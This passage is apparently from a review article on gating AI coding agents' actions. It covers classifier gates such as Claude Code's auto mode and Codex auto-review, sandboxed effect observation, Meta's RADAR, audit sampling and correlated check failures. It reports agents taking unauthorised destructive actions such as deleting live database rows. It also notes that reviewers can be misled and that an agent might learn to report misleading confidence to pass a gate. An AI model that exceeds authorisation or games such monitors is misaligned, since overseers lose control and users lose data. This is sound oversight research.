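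The paper suggests learning the weights by lowering an agent's weight according to the total error of the forecasts based on its past messages. This method does not measure the overlap, so a reviewer who is accurate but repetitive would keep a high weight. Errors also add up over time, so an agent that the controller consults often would lose weight to one that it rarely consults, even if the first is more accurate. Using average error would avoid this second problem. To solve the first, the controller has to model the dependence between messages directly, for example by learning what a third approval has meant in past tasks where the same reviewer had already approved twice.

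Learning what messages mean is difficult because agents write free text, and the link between a kind of message and the outcome can change when a developer updates a model. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend recalibrating continually, updating more cautiously when forecasts start to drift, and deferring to a person when the belief is fragile. Their critics could fairly reply that the controller, instead of the agent, then has to produce a calibrated forecast.

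### Objections to a separate controller

Papamarkou and colleagues think a controller becomes worthwhile as tasks get longer, mistakes become more serious and the number of tools grows. They also discuss the view that a controller is unnecessary because capable models can already choose tools and plan their work from a well-written prompt. They concede that such workflows perform well on short or low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that lacking explicit probabilities holds them back.

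That response is plausible but untested. The paper has no experiments and presents its examples as starting points, not complete algorithms. The nearest evidence comes from a small artificial problem, in which Shihab and colleagues' value-of-advice gate did better when it updated its forecast after each reply. The researchers already knew what each reply meant, but a controller for real agents would have to learn this from its logs. The results for GPT-5.4 also strengthen the case for prompting, at least when the costs are moderate and the prompt states them.

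Another objection is that an agent can learn good decisions without any explicit belief. Reinforcement learning can teach it by trial and error when to run a test or ask a question, and other methods plan for the worst case. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that these approaches work, but argue that an explicit belief makes it easier to judge whether more information is worth getting and when to involve a person. Their argument is strongest when the consequences of the agent's actions vary between users, as they did for the two companies with the same database agent. If the consequences are stable and the agent can practise safely on failures like those it will face, direct training may work as well, and the developer doesn't have to model what every message means.

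## Running a gate over very many actions

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have gates that use fixed rules and a separate language model to assess what an action would do and whether the user asked for it. Gates like these do not rely on the agent's confidence, and they are the main practical alternative to calibrated forecasts. They handle so many actions that even small error rates matter.

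### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user before most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a mode that replaces most of the questions with three routes:

1. Actions that only read, such as searching the code, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
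2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the developer can reverse them with version control.
3. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so an overconfident agent's arguments can't affect the decision. More than 20 default rules specify what to block, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

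Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being tested. The classifier judged the same commands.

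| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. This suggests that the problem is constant small prompts more than human review itself.

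The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful. The experiment also compared the classifier with people clicking routinely, not with an expert paying full attention. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier beats tired users, but notes that 11% of the commands still got through and asks for more independent evidence.

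Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm happens overall.

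The March article gives error rates for an early version of the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast check outputs one word and is biased towards blocking. A slower check then reasons about whatever the fast one flagged.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
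| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

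### Where judging consequences falls short

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests with a clear aim but vague limits, such as cancelling "my stale job" when colleagues have jobs with similar names. The gate allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 93 of the agent's 253 actions were file edits, which skip the classifier. In one case, the gate blocked a command to cancel a colleague's job but allowed an edit that removed the same job from a list.

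Even among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. A gate's error rate depends strongly on the requests it receives, and Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

In a comparable system at OpenAI, Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of the system with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to proceed four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

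The reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic actions that went dangerously beyond a request. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's traffic contains too few dangerous ones. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer, which never examines actions inside the sandbox.

A command's text may not reveal what it will do. For example, "make clean" could delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because each project has its own file of instructions for the command. Caper, a gate described in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. It lists the observed effects, such as changed files and attempted connections, and a language model compares them with the user's task. Caper keeps the result if the model allows the command and otherwise restores the earlier state.

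Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file. Each has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the list of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
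| The same model with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A gate that predicted an action's effects prevented about as much harm as one that observed them, but it also blocked most of the safe counterparts. Observing the effects removed nearly all of these false alarms. With observation, a typical approval took 3.2 seconds, and the cost per task rose only slightly, from $0.017 to $0.019.

Caper can't undo effects that leave the sandbox, so it can't try out a payment or an email to a customer. A tool could also behave differently when it runs again. Neither test set included an attacker who tries to fool Caper.

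### What a distribution could add

A calibrated distribution would let users with different stakes share one gate, as with the two companies that used the same database agent. It would also help determine when the gate should ask the user. The misread consent in auto mode is a good case for this, because the user can usually say what they meant.

Suppose there is a 96% chance that the user wants a force-push, which would be worth 10 to them. In the other 4% of cases, the force-push erases a colleague's only copy of some work, a loss of 2,000. Acting without asking is worth −70.4 on average. If asking a question reduces the value by 2, asking first is worth 7.6 on average, so the agent should ask despite the 96% chance that the user wants the force-push.

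A predictive distribution would not help with actions that skip the gate, such as the file edits in auto mode. It also could not distinguish between Wu and colleagues' twin tasks using only the request and command. With equal numbers of dangerous and safe tools, a calibrated forecast based on that text would give every task a 50% chance of being dangerous. The gate has to inspect the tool or run it somewhere safe, and a forecast can at most show that this check is worth doing.

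More evidence also doesn't guarantee a better forecast. When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and tool outputs, it did worse on dangerous actions that went beyond the user's request.

Some actions can be banned without forecasting their risk. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's rules against particular tools apply in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, ban the most dangerous deletion commands outright. Such a ban blocks the occasional useful deletion, but nobody has to estimate a one in 10,000 risk to apply it.

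### The arithmetic of a million actions

If 0.1% of a million actions are harmful, a gate that catches 89% of the harmful ones, as auto mode did in the tester experiment, stops 890 and lets 110 through. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 safe actions, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so only 890 of its 10,880 alarms, or 8%, are real. The table compares this gate with the two stages of auto mode, using the miss rates for real dangerous actions.

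| Gate | Harmful actions let through | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 89%, wrongly flags 1% | 110 | 10,880 | 8% |
| Auto mode's fast check alone | 66 | 85,849 | 1% |
| Both of auto mode's checks | 170 | 4,826 | 17% |

Sending every flagged action to a person could remove most of the gate's benefit. If reviewers approved flagged actions as readily as the paid testers did, they would stop only about 121 of the 890 harmful ones, and the total number of harmful actions let through would rise from 110 to 879. A clear warning might make reviewers more careful, but 92% of the warnings would be false.

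A gate can use calibrated forecasts to send scarce reviewers the cases where they help most. Suppose a safe action is worth 50, a harmful one costs 1,000 and a review costs 10. Without a reviewer, the gate should run an action if its chance of harm is below 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. The table sorts the same million actions into four invented groups and shows how much a perfect review would add, before subtracting the cost of the review.

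| Chance of harm | Actions | Harmful actions | Decision without a review | Value added by a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 300 | Block | 20 |
| 15% | 2,000 | 300 | Block | 42.5 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 200 | Run | 20 |
| 0.02% | 987,500 | 200 | Run | 0.2 |

With enough reviewers, all 12,500 actions with a risk of 2% or more are worth reviewing. If people can review only 2,000, they should review the 15% group, while the gate blocks the 60% group and runs the 2% group without review. Starting with the riskiest actions would use 500 of those reviews on actions the gate would usually be right to block. With fewer reviewers, the range of forecasts worth reviewing narrows towards 4.8%, where running and blocking are equally good.

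Reviewers' mistakes change this plan, as in the earlier calculation for imperfect reviewers. In the 15% group, a reviewer who never blocks a safe action must catch at least 78% of the harmful ones for review to be worthwhile. Relying on a reviewer who catches only 13.6% would do much more damage than blocking the actions automatically.

Meta's RADAR system uses a learned risk score to decide which code changes can go live without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that flagging the riskiest 10% of changes can catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Changes from automated tools with a good record can skip human review if they are among the safest 50% and pass other checks, including one by a language model. For most other automated tools, the limit is the safest 20%.

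RADAR reviewed about 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them live. The changes it put live caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so most of this difference may come from the selection rather than the quality of the automated review.

Limits based on rank make the number of human reviews easy to control, but they do not keep the amount of risk constant. If the safest 50% of changes skip review, half of all changes will skip it even in a month when every change is unusually dangerous. A limit on a calibrated probability would send more changes to people in such a month.

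### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a gate blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have caused harm. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether someone reoffends only if a judge releases them. The paper also gives an example in which a model trained only on accepted cases moves to its most extreme setting, because every case it accepts turns out well. Similarly, if a gate wrongly blocked all software releases, its log would contain no successful releases that could be used to correct it.

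The usual remedy is to check a random sample. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends running a few of the actions a gate rejected to measure how often the gate was wrong. For dangerous actions, this means running them in a sandbox or asking an expert to judge them. Allowed actions need checks too, since a user may never notice a leak.

Random checks find few rare harms. In the million-action example, the first gate lets through 989,120 actions, of which 110 are harmful. A 1% sample of these would contain about one harmful action on average and would have a one in three chance of containing none. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of cases fail. A 99% chance of finding at least one of the 110 harmful actions would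 take about 41,000 audits.

A developer can check risky-looking actions more often than others and weight the results to correct for the imbalance. If auditors check a quarter of one group, each harmful action they find there counts as four. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that such a weighted estimate is right on average even when the model predicting the outcomes is wrong, provided the evaluator sets the sampling rates in advance. The paper recommends random human audits as the default when there is money for them.

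Some of the sample should still come from actions that look safe. In a simulation in *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026), outcomes changed but the visible records did not reveal it. With about 100 audits, choosing cases evenly at random gave a typical error of 0.058, compared with 0.066 for concentrating on the kinds of cases that had gone wrong before. The simulation was designed to make past errors misleading, so it shows that this danger is possible but not how common it is.

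Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn spot checks into a rule that adjusts itself. An expert reviews every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and a random share $\gamma$ of the rest. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The aim is for a share $\alpha$ of all errors to escape review, and the method guarantees that

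$$|\text{share that escapes} - \alpha| \le \frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments and $n$ is the expected number of errors. The share is the expected number of escaped errors divided by $n$. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor or the agent changes over time, but it assumes that the expert always recognises an error.

If $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\gamma$ is 1%, the right side is 120/$n$. With a 10% target and 1,000 harmful actions, the guarantee limits the share that escapes to 22%. With 100 harmful actions, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues propose a different error measure for rare errors. In their experiments on screening harmful requests and labelling text and other data, the method kept errors near the target with fewer reviews than the alternatives. These tasks are simpler than judging an agent's actions.

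Random checks also matter because an agent rewarded for passing a gate may learn to report misleading confidence. A checker may also learn to stay silent if training rewards silence, so in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a judge reviews some unflagged answers at random.

### Changes that upset calibration

A forecast can lose its calibration when the mix of actions changes, even if the gate stays the same. If 0.05% of the million actions are harmful instead of 0.1%, the share of alarms that are real falls from 8% to 4%. A reviewer who still treats each alarm as an 8% risk will estimate twice the actual risk.

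Updates to the gate have a similar effect. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Forecasts based on the old version's record would have been wrong for the new one.

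Developers can keep a set of labelled actions and rerun it after every change to the agent, the gate or the tools. A fixed set won't show how users have changed, so developers also need to audit random samples of new actions. Gibbs and colleagues correct the confidence scores with a step function, much as isotonic regression does, but update the function after each audit. They prove that, over enough decisions, the average corrected score matches the actual success rate within broad ranges of the original score.

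RADAR also limits how much damage a bad forecast can do. Meta's automated tools for rewriting code need a 60-day record with no incidents before their changes can skip human review, and each tool has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. When Meta raised the risk limit for some tools from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, incident rates stayed low. Adams and colleagues did not assign changes at random or run statistical tests on this step, so other improvements made at the same time could have hidden an increase in risk.

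### Rare harms and the cost of forecasting

The most severe harms may never appear in a random sample, and by the rule of three, even a long record without harm rules out only fairly high rates of harm. Developers can instead plant dangerous actions to measure how many the gate catches, and separately estimate how often agents propose such actions. OpenAI's synthetic tests do the first. The planted actions have to resemble real ones, since auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in one set and 81% in another. If neither estimate is reliable, a fixed ban or careful human review is safer than relying on a forecast.

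Careful forecasts also take time and money. Sampling five forecasts for each of a million actions takes five million model calls. If auto mode's fast check selected which actions to forecast, only about 86,000 would need five forecasts each, or roughly 430,000 calls on top of the million fast checks. But the 66 harmful actions that pass the fast check would never be forecast. In Anthropic's tests, the second check also let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, so more reasoning does not always make a gate safer.

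### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a company keeps three backups, each with a 1% chance of deletion. If the deletions are independent, the chance of losing all three is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. If the backups share a cause, such as one command that deletes everything in an account, the chance is one in a hundred. Even a small shared risk matters. If the common cause accounts for a tenth of each backup's 1%, the chance of losing all three is about one in 1,000. Only a joint predictive distribution shows the difference.

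The same arithmetic applies to checks on an agent. In the million-action example, adding a second classifier with the same error rates and independent mistakes would cut the harmful actions that get through from 110 to about 12, but raise false alarms from 9,990 to about 19,900. An exact copy of the first classifier would make the same mistakes and still let all 110 through.

The tester experiment provides a rare measurement of how often two checks miss the same commands. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a gap that chance would not easily explain. Both checks missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their mistakes had been independent. A tired reviewer placed behind the classifier would therefore catch even fewer of its misses than the overall refusal rate of 13.6% suggests.

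Copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) lists this kind of overlap as a weakness in its method, because it used models from one family to judge that family's reviews, and language models can favour outputs like their own. Using models from different companies may not be enough to avoid the problem, since the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly made the same wrong forecasts.

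Checks are less likely to miss the same dangerous actions if they use different evidence. A language model can read the command, a sandbox can show which files it changes, and a query can confirm that another backup exists. Developers can run the same dangerous test actions through every check and count how many get past all of them, instead of multiplying the separate miss rates.

Actions can also fail together because they share a cause. Suppose copies of an agent clean up 1,000 tables, each with a 0.1% chance of being ruined. The average loss is one table whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of losing more than ten tables is about one in 100 million. If they would all come from the same misunderstanding, the chance of losing all 1,000 tables is one in 1,000. Running ten clean-ups first and checking the results before starting the rest would limit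 that loss to ten tables.
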